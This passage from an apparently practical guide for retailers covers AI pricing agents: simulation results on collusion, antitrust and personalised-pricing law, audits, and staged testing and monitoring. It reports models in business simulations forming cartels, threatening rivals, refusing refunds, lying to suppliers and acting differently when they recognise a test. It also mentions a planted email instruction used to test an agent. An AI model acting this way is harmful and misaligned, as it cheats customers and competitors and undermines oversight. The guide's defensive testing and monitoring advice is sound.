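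Later versions did not improve steadily. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.8 fixed prices less often than its predecessors and no longer deceived anyone. But in one pact it raised its main drink prices by about 34% after reasoning that the simulation's rules did not forbid coordination. It also threatened a competitor with a price war for leaving the agreed price, an explicit version of the retaliation in the kettle example.

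Two weeks later, Claude Fable 5 was the only model to propose a pact in five Arena games against Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, according to Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026). Opus 4.8 accepted such proposals, but GPT-5.5 never did, although it had joined cartels in an earlier round. In other business simulations, Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12. If the two models were equally inclined to collude, a gap that large would still appear about one time in ten, so the ranking is uncertain. Fable 5 also sent about six times as many emails to other agents, which gave it more chances to propose a pact, but a larger share of its emails were about coordination too.

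Claude Opus 5 proposed or joined cartels in all six of its Arena games. It broke 11 truces, compared with two for GPT-5.6 Sol and one for Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. According to the business magazine Inc. Russia, GPT-5.6 Sol persuaded its rivals not to sell drinks that cost $1.50 for less than $2.15, then immediately cut its own price to $2.14. Opus 5's water sales dropped to zero overnight. When Opus 5 matched the $2.14 price the next day, GPT-5.6 Sol asked management to punish Opus 5 for breaking the pact.

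When a competitor breaks a price-fixing agreement by lowering a price, customers benefit, at least for a while. Breaking the agreement is no defence in law, because agreeing to fix prices is itself illegal.

Opus 5 also pursued profit at customers' expense when handling refunds, paying them $8.54 in total across its six Arena games. In one game, it reasoned that ignoring customers' emails would save money and carried no clear penalty. GPT-5.6 Sol paid $655 in refunds and still finished ahead, according to TechRepublic, so winning did not require refusing refunds.

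The newest results are better on collusion. None of the three models colluded in the September games, and Andon Labs found that Opus 5.5 considered and rejected it about thirty times. But Opus 5.5 still refused refunds, and Grok 4.7 refused most of them and lied to its rivals. All three models lied to suppliers. In one solo run, Opus 5.5 lowered the prices it had paid by about 21% and presented the results as a former distributor's prices. A retailer that tested only for collusion would have missed the refused refunds and the lies.

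Four games are also too few to rule out a rare problem. If a model colluded in a quarter of its games, there would be a 32% chance (0.75⁴) of seeing no collusion in four.

### What the models knew about the simulation

Many of the notes suggest that the agents recognised they were being tested. Fable 5 considered skipping a refund because customers were "part of the simulation anyway". It called price fixing unethical and illegal "even in a simulation", but later in the same game described a price-fixing deal as "market stabilization" with "plausible deniability".

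An agent that knows it is in a simulation could behave worse than it would in a real shop. In many games, players are supposed to bluff and betray each other, and a person who does so isn't necessarily dishonest in business. The same agent might refuse to collude if it believed its customers were real.

Recognising the simulation could also make an agent's results look better. Opus 4.8 sometimes turned down a pact because it expected the simulation to punish it. That reason would disappear in a real shop, where nobody reads the agent's emails. Opus 5.5's refusals might come from a general unwillingness to collude or from recognising a test for collusion, and the score is the same either way.

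According to Inc. Russia, Andon Labs co-founder Lukas Petersson argues that people normally know the difference between a game and real life, while nobody has shown that current models do. This is a good reason to take the games seriously. They show that several models can propose, conceal and enforce a cartel without anyone suggesting it, but nobody knows how often an agent would do this in a real shop, with ordinary instructions and no email contact with rivals.

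### The law on agreements

In the United States, section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements that restrain trade. Price fixing between competitors is illegal whatever the reason for it, and a company can be criminally fined up to $100 million. A shop that watches a rival's public prices and decides by itself not to undercut them has not broken the Act, even if the rival does the same, because the two have made no agreement.

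It is mostly lawful for pricing agents to learn, without communicating, not to undercut each other, although this can cost customers as much as a cartel would. The retailer faces far more legal risk if the agents message each other. American courts have not settled how to treat an agreement between two agents whose owners didn't know about it, but a retailer would be rash to rely on its ignorance as a defense, since Air Canada's attempt to blame its chatbot failed.

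The law is clear when people agree to fix prices and use software to carry out the agreement. In 2015, David Topkins pleaded guilty in the United States to fixing the prices of posters on Amazon with other sellers, who used pricing software to keep to the agreement. In 2016, Britain's CMA fined the poster seller Trod £163,371 for a similar agreement with a rival, GB eye. The two companies set their repricing software not to undercut each other.

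### RealPage and the state laws

RealPage sells software that recommends rents to American landlords. The Justice Department sued it in August 2024, alleging that it used private lease data supplied by competing landlords to recommend rents to all of them. Under a settlement the department announced in November 2025, RealPage agreed not to use rivals' private data when it calculates a rent, to train its models only on private data at least a year old, and to remove or redesign features that discouraged rent cuts. It admitted no wrongdoing. The settlement does not bind other companies, but a retailer can use it as a guide to which practices concern the government.

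Using the same software as a rival does not by itself violate antitrust law. In *Gibson v. Cendyn* (2025), a federal appeals court rejected a claim against Las Vegas hotels that had bought the same pricing program. The customers who sued did not claim that the program passed one hotel's confidential data to another, and the hotels were free to ignore its recommendations.

Since 1 January 2026, California law has covered any "common pricing algorithm", meaning a method that two or more businesses use to influence prices with competitors' data. The data can be public, so the definition can include an ordinary repricer that reads rivals' websites. Using such a tool is illegal if it forms part of an agreement to restrain trade, or if somebody coerces another business into adopting the price it recommends. The law also lets plaintiffs start a case with less evidence to rule out that each business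 acted independently. A separate act raised the maximum criminal fine for a company to $6 million.

New York's ban on coordination through software, in force since December 2025, covers only residential rents. The example shop's kettle prices fall under the state's general competition law. New York also has a disclosure law for pricing algorithms, but it applies to personalised prices.

### The European and British position

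European Union law forbids agreements between competitors to coordinate prices. It also forbids "concerted practices", a looser form of cooperation in which competitors knowingly coordinate instead of facing the risks of competition. A company may still adapt intelligently to a rival's public prices. Under the European Commission's 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors, a company is responsible for its pricing algorithm, much as it is for an employee. Fines can reach 10% of worldwide turnover. British law has the same basic structure and maximum fine.

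The EU's highest court considered coordination through a shared supplier in *Eturas* (2016). An online booking system used by Lithuanian travel agencies sent them a message saying it would cap discounts at 3%, and then applied the cap. The court held that agencies that knew of the message could be presumed to have taken part in the coordination unless they objected, for example by publicly distancing themselves or reporting it to the authorities. If a pricing vendor tells the example shop that all its clients will stop discounting kettles, somebody has to read the message and object, because an agent that just files it away could leave the shop liable.

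| Situation | United States | EU and UK |
|---|---|---|
| Agents agree on a price in messages | Illegal if the law attributes the agreement to their owners, which is likely | Illegal; the company answers for its software |
| Programs learn not to undercut, without contact | Generally legal | Generally legal |
| Rivals pool private data through one supplier | Legal risk is high, especially if the supplier also aligns prices | Legal risk is high, even without a formal agreement |
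| Rivals use the same software, each with its own data | Generally legal; stricter conditions in California | Generally legal |

### Closing the channels between rival agents

The checks below are recommended practice. Researchers have used some of the same methods in simulations, but nobody has published a trial of them in a working shop.

The first step is to stop the pricing agent from writing to competitors. Software outside the agent should let it send messages only to approved suppliers and the shop's staff. An instruction not to discuss prices is worth adding, but the agent may not follow it. Fable 5 set itself a rule and broke it within a single game.

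Competitors can also share pricing plans in less obvious ways than emailing each other. A supplier can pass on another customer's plans, as in "the other shops are holding at $25". A rival's agent can pose as a shopper and ask the service agent whether the price will go up next week. The service agent should therefore quote only current prices, and the shop should keep supplier emails away from the agent that sets prices. A separate program can extract the new cost from those emails and pass on only that.

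A shop that sells wholesale to competitors needs more separation between those sales and its retail pricing. In the Arena, Opus 5 offered rivals cheaper stock if they charged the retail prices it preferred. The example shop should have people handle any sale to another retailer and keep its pricing agent out of those conversations.

### Keeping a record of the inputs

The shop should log every input the agent used to set a price, along with its source, the time and the agent's instructions at that moment. If a regulator asks why a kettle went from $25 to $27, the shop can point to a reason such as a higher cost or a fall in stock. The log should also show whether each rival price came from a public page. It should never contain a rival's future prices, sales figures or stock levels.

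If a vendor's software recommends the price, the shop should ask the vendor in writing whether other clients' private data affect the recommendation, and whether the software makes it harder to reject a price increase than a price cut. If the vendor won't answer, the shop can't measure the risk. Staff must also be free to reject recommendations, and the log should record how often they do.

Searching the agent's notes for words such as "truce", "price war" and "stabilise" takes little effort and would have caught several of the Arena's cartels. Finding none of these words is only weak evidence that the agent isn't coordinating, because it can coordinate without writing about it.

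### A benchmark based on cost

A shop can compare the agent's prices with the price that would maximise its own profit if rivals kept theirs unchanged. At that price:

**(price − cost) ÷ price = 1 ÷ elasticity**

The formula uses elasticity without its minus sign. With a cost of $17 and an elasticity of 3.125, it gives a margin of 32%, which is normal for the example shop, and therefore a price of $25. If the agent raises the price to $27.50 while the cost stays the same, the margin rises to 38%. The formula gives that margin only if elasticity has fallen to about 2.6, so a reviewer should ask whether customers have become less sensitive to price.

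The elasticity estimate must come from times when the shop changed its price and its rivals did not. If rivals follow every increase, customers have nowhere cheaper to go and sales barely fall. Elasticity then looks low, and the coordinated price will satisfy the formula.

The German study suggests a second comparison that doesn't require estimating elasticity. Suppose the shop sells 500 products that nobody else stocks and 500 similar ones that one or two rivals also sell with automated prices. If costs change by similar amounts in both groups but margins rise only in the second, the agent may have stopped competing. The rise could also have an innocent cause, such as a rival running out of stock, so it is a reason to investigate but doesn't prove coordination.

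### Testing the response to a rival's price cut

The most direct test is based on what Calvano and colleagues did to their programs. The shop runs the agent on a copy of its data, without publishing any prices, and changes one rival's price in the copy.

| Change in the test | What a competing agent would do | What would be suspicious |
|---|---|---|
| The rival cuts a kettle from $25 to $23 for one day | Match the cut, or accept fewer sales | Drop far below $23, then return to $25 as soon as the rival does |
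| The kettle's cost falls by $2 | Pass on part of the saving | Stay at exactly the rival's price |
| The rival's current price is the same, but in one version it undercut the shop last week | Charge the same in both versions | Charge less after the undercutting |

The last test separates retaliation from ordinary price matching. The testers should compare two versions of the same scenario, one in which the rival cut its price last week and one in which it didn't. In both, they should tell the agent that the rival's price is fixed at the same level for the day, so last week's cut doesn't affect today's profit. An agent that still charges less after the cut is punishing the rival. A language model's answers vary slightly between runs, so the shop should run each version about 50 times. If prices typically vary by $1 between runs, a difference of more than about 40 cents between the two averages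 is unlikely to be chance.

Passing the test doesn't guarantee competitive prices. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues proved that prices can rise without any retaliation, and the agent may also recognise that it is being tested. The shop should therefore use test data that looks like an ordinary working day and combine the test with the cost benchmark. It should repeat both checks when it changes the model or the wording of the instructions, since a few phrases were enough to change prices in the GPT-4 experiments.

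The shop should not raise a price on its live website to test whether rivals follow, because repeated public increases of that kind can serve as an invitation to coordinate.

If staff find signs in the tests or logs that an agent has reached an understanding with a competitor, they should cut off its access to prices, keep all the records and call a competition lawyer the same day. Speed matters because many authorities waive the fine for the first member of a cartel to report it. In the British poster case, GB eye reported the agreement and paid no fine.

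## Checking for different prices to different customers

Price coordination raises the price for every customer. A shop can also charge two customers different amounts for the same kettle, and there are four ways this can happen:

- **Over time:** the kettle costs everyone $25 at noon and $26 at one o'clock.
- **By place:** it costs $25 in one store and $26 in another, where rents are higher or rivals are further away.
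- **At random:** software assigns customers to two groups by chance, shows one group $25 and the other $26, and counts how many in each group buy.
- **By person:** a customer sees $26 because data about her suggest that she will pay it.

A shopper who sees $26 while her neighbour sees $25 can't tell why the prices differ. The neighbour may have loaded the page a minute earlier, chosen another branch or been assigned to a different group in a price experiment, or the two may have different shopping histories. Only the last of these explanations is personalised pricing. Checking both prices at the same moment and for the same store rules out the first two. To distinguish random assignment from the use of personal data, somebody has to compare many shoppers and see whether anything about them predicts the price.

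The categories can also overlap, as when a price varies by place but the shop knows the place only from data about the customer. The Associated Press reports that California prosecutors sued Target in 2022, alleging that its app showed lower prices before shoppers entered a store and higher ones inside. Target said that prices can vary across stores and channels and that it did not personalise them. It agreed to pay $5 million and accepted a ban on raising prices through geofencing, which detects when a phone enters an area.

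### The Instacart experiment

The best public evidence comes from tests of prices on Instacart, an American platform for ordering groceries from local stores. The non-profits Consumer Reports, More Perfect Union (a news organisation) and Groundwork Collaborative (an advocacy group) ran the tests in September 2025. Groundwork Collaborative's *Same Cart Different Price* (2025) describes five tests, each at a different Safeway or Target store. In four of them, volunteers joined a video call and added the same 18 to 20 items to their baskets at the same time. In the fifth, volunteers met in person in Washington. Of the 437 people who sent in prices, 193 supplied complete and correct screenshots.

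About 74% of the items had more than one price. For those items, the highest price was on average 13% above the lowest, and the largest gap was 23%. Whole baskets differed by about 7% on average. At a Safeway in Seattle, the same groceries cost $114.34, $119.85 or $123.93.

The researchers then checked whether age, race, gender, income or past use of Instacart explained the prices, and found only small differences that could easily be due to chance. This fits Instacart's statement that it assigned shoppers to groups at random and used no personal data. But the tests averaged fewer than 40 usable shoppers per store, so they could have missed a small effect from these factors. The researchers also had no shopping histories for the Safeway customers. Instacart acknowledged that brands advertising on its platform may use data on shoppers' behaviour to choose discounts.

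The most widely repeated figure was an annual cost of about $1,200, which is 7% of the $17,424 that Instacart says a family of four spends on groceries. Instacart told CBS News (*Why AI could end the price tag as we know it*) that this reflected an "atypical" basket with the greatest possible price difference for every item. The basket may well have been atypical, but the method compared totals that real shoppers saw rather than adding up the greatest possible difference for each item.

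A more serious problem is that the estimate compares a family that always gets the highest total with one that always gets the lowest. If Instacart reassigned shoppers at random for each new experiment, most of that gap would average out over a year. The researchers tested each store once, so they couldn't tell whether it did. The study also doesn't show whether the experiments raised prices overall. In Seattle, 62% of shoppers saw a box of crackers at $4.89, its highest price, which may have been the normal price.

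Such experiments produce price changes unrelated to the season or to demand, which ordinary sales records lack. Instacart claims that its pricing software can raise a grocer's sales by 1% to 3%. According to CBS (2025), the company said that only ten retailers took part and that the tests were not dynamic pricing because prices never changed in real time. It nevertheless announced an end to the tests on 22 December 2025, according to the Associated Press' *Instacart ends a program that tested how much shoppers would pay* (2025). Groundwork Collaborative's *Facing Backlash and FTC Probe, Instacart Ends Pricing Experiments* (2025) attributes this decision to the public reaction and pressure from Washington.

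### McDonald's and Walmart

In 2026, Reuters examined the pricing tool that McDonald's offers its franchisees, using screenshots and interviews with nine people who knew the company's strategy. Modern Retail's *Pricing tactics come under scrutiny in the age of AI* reports that the tool's suggestions depend partly on "customer willingness to pay in your area". McDonald's responded that the tool only recommends prices for each restaurant and that franchisees decide what to charge.

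Both accounts can be true, because an estimate for a whole area gives everyone in the restaurant the same price. The screenshots are therefore evidence that prices vary by location. A separate consumer lawsuit alleges that the tool uses competing restaurants' private sales data to coordinate prices. McDonald's says the allegation is inaccurate.

The dispute over Walmart concerns what it might do in future. In September its chief executive, John Furner, promised that neither the company nor its shopping assistant, Sparky, would set prices according to who the customer is. Groundwork then published research on Walmart's patent applications. Groundwork said the applications described building shopper profiles and using them to set individual prices. In one, it said, a customer with tuna in the basket might get a different price for mayonnaise.

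Walmart's head of corporate affairs, Dan Bartlett, replied that the company does not and will not use a customer's personal information, income, shopping history or urgency to set an individual price. Walmart also said it would not renew a key patent that could have allowed personalised prices through scan-and-go, in which customers scan products as they shop (James, 2026, *Walmart defends pricing practices, again*).

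A patent is poor evidence that a company uses an idea, since companies patent many things they never build. A company's denial that it personalises prices is not conclusive either. Jay Zagorsky of Boston University told CBS News that merchants have nothing to gain from admitting to it.

Better evidence may come from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main American consumer protection agency. On 28 October 2026 it ordered nine companies, including Walmart, Target and Instacart, to explain how they use personal data in pricing, according to the Los Angeles Times' *FTC orders Walmart, Delta and others to share how they use personal* (2026). The companies must answer within 45 days of receiving the order, and the FTC can ask a court to compel them. An earlier FTC staff report found that companies selling tools that can tailor prices and promotions had at least 250 clients, but it did not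 establish how many of those clients personalised their prices.

### Shelf labels and price surges

Critics also fear that Walmart's electronic shelf labels will help it personalise prices. A label alone is badly suited to this, because everyone in front of it sees the same price. An individual price would have to reach the customer through a phone, a loyalty account or the checkout. None of the five stores in the Instacart study had electronic labels at the time.

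Electronic labels make surge pricing, such as charging more for ice cream on a hot afternoon, technically much easier. But in the 114 American stores that researchers followed, short, unexplained price increases were almost as rare after the stores installed the labels as before.

This is good evidence that labels don't automatically lead to surges. But it comes from a single chain, and another chain might use the labels differently. It also covers only price changes over time, not price differences between customers.

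### Who gains from two prices

Suppose a product costs a shop $17. One customer would pay up to $20 for it and another up to $30.

| Pricing | $20 customer | $30 customer | Shop's gross profit | Customers' total saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One price of $30 | Doesn't buy | Pays $30 | $13 | $0 |
| One price of $20 | Pays $20 | Pays $20 | $6 | $10 |
| Two prices | Pays $20 | Pays $30 | $16 | $0 |

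Suppose a product costs a shop $17, and one customer would pay at most $20 for it and another at most $30. If the shop has to choose one price, it earns more at $30, and the first customer goes without. With two prices, the shop can sell to her for $20 and earn $3 more, while the other customer still pays $30. She saves nothing at $20, because a customer's saving is the difference between the most they would pay and the actual price. If the shop charged her $19, she would save $1.

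The case looks worse when the single price would have been $20. If four customers would pay $20 for every one who would pay $30, the shop makes a profit of $15 on five sales at $20, more than the $13 it would make on one sale at $30. Personalised prices then bring in no new buyers, and the $30 customer pays the shop an extra $10.

Competition limits the loss. If a rival sells the product to everyone at $22, the shop can't charge the second customer much more than that, however badly she wants it.

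In *Personalized Pricing and Consumer Welfare* (2023), Dubé and Misra used a pricing experiment at an online recruitment company to estimate the effect of individual prices. Profit was 19% higher than with the best single price. More than 60% of customers would benefit, but customers as a group would lose. These customers were businesses buying a subscription, so the figures may not apply to retail shoppers.

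The *Federal Trade Commission's Proposed Enforcement Policy Statement Regarding Personalized Pricing* (2026) draws a similar conclusion from the limited research, and adds that customers are less likely to benefit as the methods become more sophisticated. It also cites Rhodes and Zhou (2024), who found that consumers can be worse off when only some companies can personalise prices than when all or none can.

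The totals also don't show why a customer would pay more. The $30 customer may be rich or may need the product urgently, and a shop that sets prices by willingness to pay would charge more for either reason. The FTC's examples include a hotel that charges more because data suggest the guest is travelling to a funeral, and a grocer that charges more for milk because several children live in the household.

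### The rules in late 2026

No general US federal law bans personalised pricing, and the FTC says it has no power to prohibit the practice in all circumstances. Its August 2026 proposal relies on the existing ban on unfair or deceptive practices.

| Rule | What it covers | What it requires | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| FTC proposal | Products that customers expect to cost everyone the same | Clear disclosure that the price is personalised, on what basis and from what types of data | Changes in supply and demand, regional differences, and products such as insurance and credit |
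| Maryland and New Jersey laws | Mainly groceries | Limits on using shoppers' personal data to set prices | Certain loyalty discounts and promotions |
| New York law | Prices that an algorithm sets using the customer's personal data | A fixed notice with the price | Certain insurers, financial firms and subscription discounts |
| EU consumer law | Online, phone and doorstep sales | Telling customers before they buy that automated decision-making personalised the price | Purchases in a shop, and dynamic pricing without personalisation |

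The FTC's proposal is not yet in force. The agency extended the public comment period to 21 November, and two days later Arnold & Porter's *The FTC Ramps Up Its Pricing-Related Inquiries* (2026) still described the statement as proposed. Even a final version would not bind anyone, because the FTC would have to prove in each case that a company broke an existing law. The agency also takes no position on whether some personalised prices are unfair even when the shop fully discloses them.

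Its examples are still useful when a shop writes a notice. Calling a price "specially selected" would probably mislead customers. It would probably be enough to say that the price reflects an estimate of what the customer will pay, based on earlier purchases through the same account, if that is accurate and complete.

New York's notice must read "THIS PRICE WAS SET BY AN ALGORITHM USING YOUR PERSONAL DATA". Groundwork Collaborative objects that the notice doesn't reveal which data the shop used or whether the data raised or lowered the price. A shop that displayed only this sentence would comply in New York but would not meet the FTC's proposal, which also calls for disclosing the basis and the types of data.

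Modern Retail describes Maryland's law as a ban on dynamic pricing at grocery stores, while the Associated Press describes it as a restriction on the use of personal data. A grocer that marks down bread for everyone each evening should therefore check the act's definitions. The head of the Maryland Retailers Alliance said the group did not object to the law because the practice is uncommon in the industry. Connecticut's law covers a wider range of retail purchases. Legislators in at least 30 states considered pricing bills in 2026, so a retailer that sells nationally should expect more such laws.

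Since May 2022, the EU has required shops to tell customers when they have personalised a price, but not to explain how they did so. European data protection law separately requires a legal basis for using the personal data.

### Which customer data the agent can read

The checks below are recommended practice, and the matched-account audit adapts the Instacart study's method. The first check takes the least work. An agent told to maximise profit may start using purchase histories to set prices even if nobody suggests it, but it can't do so if it never receives them.

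The shop should list every field and tool available to the pricing agent and check the list against the 24 categories of personal information defined in the FTC's October orders. These include location, device identifiers, household status, reactions to earlier prices and anything inferred from such data, according to the National Law Review's *FTC Launches Personalized Pricing and Compensation 6(b) Study*. A postcode can also indicate income, so if the agent needs a delivery cost, a separate program can calculate it from the postcode and pass on only the amount.

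The price record should hold one price per product, with no field for the customer. This limit doesn't cover discounts, which the FTC's orders count as part of pricing. Uber and Lyft say they don't use personal data for base fares but acknowledge using it for discounts and promotions, according to *FTC probes data-driven pricing*. The shop should therefore apply the same check to the program that chooses discounts.

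It can also test the agent directly, using the same method as the test for retaliation against a rival, but with two versions of the request that differ only in the customer's details.

### An audit with matched accounts

The second check covers everything between the agent and the customer, including discounts and the website. Suppose the example shop sets up 20 pairs of accounts. The two accounts are identical in ten of the pairs, while in the other ten, one account has a year of purchases and the other is new. All 40 accounts use the same delivery address, or the same store if the retailer is a chain.

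A script then puts the same 20 products into every basket within one minute. The shop changes a tenth of its prices a day, so if the accounts checked at different times over an hour, there would be about an 8% chance that one of those products changed price in between. Within one minute, the chance is about one in 700.

For each account, the script records every item's price, any discount, the fees and the total. It should also record crossed-out "original" prices. In one Instacart test, the same ketchup was $4.99 for every shopper, but the original price shown varied from $5.29 to $5.59, so some shoppers appeared to be getting a better deal.

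| Result | Most likely cause |
|---|---|
| All accounts see the same new price at the next check | A change over time |
| Prices differ only when the delivery address or store differs | Pricing by place |
| Identical accounts see different prices | A random experiment |
| Identical accounts agree, but accounts with a purchase history consistently see different prices from new ones | Personal data |

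Random experiments and personal pricing can happen at the same time, so the shop has to compare its results with what chance alone would produce. Suppose the prices differ in all ten pairs of old and new accounts. By chance, the same type of account would pay more in at least eight of the ten pairs about 11% of the time, and in all ten about 0.2% of the time. Eight out of ten is a reason to test more accounts, while ten out of ten is strong evidence that purchase history affects the price.

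The shop should repeat the audit on several days with different baskets, because an experiment may cover only a few products. But it shouldn't count repeated checks of the same accounts as new pairs, since the software may keep an account in the same experimental group for weeks. The shop should choose in advance which characteristics to test, because if it compares 20 of them and accepts any result that chance would produce 5% of the time, it should expect one false alarm.

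Invented accounts may miss personalisation that depends on a real browsing history or on data bought from other companies. Employees who agree to lend their own accounts can help detect it. A script should still collect the prices, because more than half of the people who sent in Instacart prices had incomplete or incorrect records.

A retailer can also log every price it displays, which outside researchers can't do. If it intends to charge everyone the same, it can set an alarm to go off whenever two customers see different prices for a product in the same minute, unless the difference comes from an approved discount or a price change during that minute.

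These logs won't cover other companies' websites. Instacart showed shoppers several prices for the same goods from Target stores, although Target said it had no business relationship with the platform. Instacart later acknowledged that it had copied Target's public prices, added a charge, and been testing how large that charge should be. A retailer should therefore run the same baskets on any platform that sells its goods, even if it has no contract with that platform.

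## Testing, monitoring and human review

An audit with matched accounts tests for one fault in a shop's prices. Before an agent sets any real price, the shop also needs to know how the agent handles a whole day's work, including days when its data are wrong. The safest order is to replay past days, then run the agent on live data without carrying out its decisions, then let it price a few products. This order is recommended practice, and the pass marks below are judgements for the example shop.

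| Stage | What the agent does | What permits the next stage | What sends the agent back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replay | Reprices 30 past days that contain 300 planted errors | No error puts a price below cost or above the ceiling into the copied price record, and the agent itself catches at least 270 | One such price, or fewer than 270 caught |
| Shadow mode | Works on live data for four weeks, with no effect on customers | No serious error in 300 randomly chosen decisions, and few enough alerts for staff to handle | One serious error, or a growing backlog of alerts |
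| Small live trial | Prices 200 products for four weeks | No serious error in about 560 changes, and no clear loss of profit | One serious error, or a clear loss of profit |

Here, a serious error means a price more than 10% away from what a careful person with correct data would charge. After any failure, the shop repairs the fault, adds the error to its collection of planted errors and starts again with a replay.

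### Replaying past days with planted errors

In a replay, the agent receives the data from a past day in the order they arrived, and its tools write to a copy of the price record. It must not see anything that arrived later. If the data for 3 March include sales from 4 March, the agent can look up how customers behaved, and its prices will seem better than they are.

The shop then plants errors for which it knows the right response. Good candidates are a cost entered in cents instead of dollars, a cost file whose entries have moved up a row, the price of a case listed as the price of one kettle, a rival's price of $2.50, and a supplier's email with a hidden instruction to cut prices. At ten a day, the shop plants 300 errors in 30 days.

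It helps to run the replay first without the price floors and other hard limits, to see how often the agent notices a bad input by itself, and then with them, to see whether any error gets past both the agent and the limits. An agent that passes only because of the floors is still a risk, since some wrong prices are still above them.

The 300 errors should be as varied as possible. If they were only ten mistakes in thirty versions each, staff would learn little about how the agent handles any other mistake. Staff should also keep some errors back for a final test, because an agent repeatedly repaired against the same set can end up handling those errors and few others.

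A replay is poor evidence about profit. If the shop sold ten kettles at $25 on a past day and the agent would have charged $23, nobody knows how many the shop would have sold at that price. A statistical model can estimate the number, but the result then depends on the model's assumptions about how customers respond to price.

### Shadow mode

In shadow mode, the agent runs on live data and the shop records its decisions without carrying them out. This reveals problems that tidy historical data can hide, such as an incomplete file from a supplier or a rival's website that blocks the program collecting its prices. A four-week trial will include several weekends, the end of a month and probably a promotion.

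Staff still set the real prices, so the shop can compare them with the agent's. If the two differ by more than 5% on 100 of the day's 2,000 changes, a person who spends a minute on each of those 100 needs an hour and 40 minutes. The reviewer should see both prices without knowing which is the agent's, because staff make mistakes too.

The shop also has to choose which prices the agent starts from each morning. If it starts from the shop's real prices, a slow drift stays hidden, because an agent that takes 3% off a $25 kettle every day would propose $24.25 every morning. Starting it instead from a second copy of the price record, updated with the agent's own prices, lets staff see the cuts add up.

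In shadow mode, customers and rivals can't react to the agent's prices because they never see them. A shadow test by one of the two textbook sellers would not have revealed the loop that raised the price to $23.7 million, because the other seller's program would not have responded to the test prices.

### A small live trial

For the live trial, the shop picks 200 products at random from all departments and lets the agent price them. Staff continue to price 200 similar products for comparison. At the shop's normal rate of price changes, the agent makes about 20 a day, so a person can check them all in 20 minutes.

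The trial is better at revealing serious errors than at measuring profit. Two hundred average products sell about 1,680 units in four weeks, and chance can easily make two groups of that size differ by 7%. If the agent's products sell 3% more than the others, the shop has learned almost nothing about whether the agent's prices are better. With 2,000 products in each group, chance differences shrink to about 2%. The shop should expand the trial to 2,000 products before it judges profit, and only then to the whole range. It should still release each bulk change in stages.

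The agent goes through the replay again whenever it gets a new model, new instructions, a new tool or a new source of data. A shop that has kept its test data can do this overnight, so the rule adds little work.

### What to log

The log of inputs that helps a shop answer a competition regulator is also the starting point for monitoring. The shop should add:

- every action the agent requests, including those the limits refuse
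- the price before and after each change
- the version of the model
- who approved a change and how long they looked at it
- every decision by staff to overrule the agent
- orders, refunds and promises to customers, with a reference number that links each one to the price involved

Refused requests are useful to record, though they are easy to leave out because they don't change any prices. If the limits normally refuse five requests a day and then refuse 60 in an hour, something is wrong, and the shop can find the problem before a customer does. Approval times can show when reviewers are moving too fast to check each change, as when someone approves 40 changes in two minutes, an average of three seconds each.

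The programs that carry out the actions should write the log, and the agent should have no access to it.

### Signals to watch

The normal values in this table follow from the example shop's figures where possible. The other normal values and the alert levels are judgements that a real shop would adjust after a few weeks.

| Signal | Normal | Alert | Possible cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of price changes | 83 an hour | 150 in an hour | A bulk change nobody planned |
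| Size of price changes | Mostly under 5% | An average above 8% for an hour | A wrong unit or a shifted cost file |
| Products priced below cost | Only approved clearance items | Any other product | A wrong cost or a missing floor |
| Sales of 200 products the agent has just repriced | 2.5 an hour | 10 in an hour | Prices far too low |
| Refunds | 75 a day | More than 100 a day | Faulty goods, or an agent that grants every request |
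| Complaints about the price charged | Two a day | Six in a day | Customers paying more than the displayed price |
| Displayed and charged price | Equal | Any difference lasting over a minute | An old page on the website |

Sales spikes are hard to detect because most products sell slowly. An average product sells 0.3 units a day. If sales come evenly through the day, an alarm that goes off whenever a product sells twice in an hour would give about 37 false alarms a day across 20,000 products. Raising the threshold to three sales would cut that to about one a week. But an average product with twenty times its normal demand still sells only once every four hours, so the stricter alarm would usually miss it.

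The alert works much better if it adds up the sales of all the products that one action repriced. If the agent misprices 200 average products and demand rises twentyfold, together they sell 50 units an hour and reach the alert level of ten units in about 12 minutes.

A program can check displayed and charged prices against the price record by opening a product's page and putting the product in a basket. It should do this for each product right after its price changes. If it also checked 500 other products an hour, it would cover the whole range in 40 hours.

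### Why alerts overwhelm people

Suppose 10 of the example shop's 2,000 daily price changes are wrong. A detector catches 90% of wrong changes and mistakenly flags 2% of good ones, which sounds accurate. It raises these alerts:

- real: 10 × 90% = 9
- false: 1,990 × 2% = about 40

The staff therefore get about 49 alerts a day, and only 18% of them are real. If each alert takes five minutes to investigate, the staff need just over four hours to check them all. Six such detectors, for orders, refunds and so on, would create more than 24 hours of work a day.

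| Wrong changes a day | Good changes flagged | Alerts | Real alerts | Share that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2% | 49 | 9 | 18% |
| 2 | 2% | 42 | 2 | 4% |
| 10 | 0.2% | 13 | 9 | 69% |
| 200 | 2% | 216 | 180 | 83% |

As the agent makes fewer mistakes, a larger share of the alerts are false. When it makes only two wrong changes a day, 96% of alerts are false, and a reviewer who has dismissed 40 in a row will probably dismiss the next one too. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarises earlier research in which false alarms often led people to stop relying on an automated aid.

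The shop can reduce the number of alerts by grouping those with the same cause. If a shifted cost file makes 200 prices wrong, staff need one alert about the file instead of 180 about individual products. The shop can then rank the remaining alerts by possible loss, so that a best seller listed at a tenth of its correct price comes before a slow-selling kettle that is 6% too cheap.

A second, independent check also helps, but it rejects some real alerts. If it confirms 90% of the real alerts and only 10% of the false ones, the number of alerts falls from 49 to 12 a day, of which 8 are real. The shop then misses two wrong changes a day instead of one.

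### Approving every change

If a person had to approve every change, no detector would be needed, but reviewing 2,000 changes at one minute each would take 33 hours, the daily work of more than four full-time employees. A reviewer could spot a kettle mispriced at $2.50 in ten seconds, but a full minute allows time to look up the cost and the reason for the change.

People also tend to rely too much on automated output and discount evidence against it, a habit called automation bias. A reviewer may approve a bad price because the agent recommended it, or overlook one because no alert flagged it. With 49 alerts a day, reviewers may not look at the other 1,951 changes at all.

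Recent evidence suggests that the problem is real but varies widely. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites signs of it in AI-assisted decisions, including medical diagnosis, and says its size seems to depend on the task, the screen design and who is accountable. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), members of the general public followed incorrect advice at a rate of 9.0%, compared with 3.9% for cadets at the US Military Academy.

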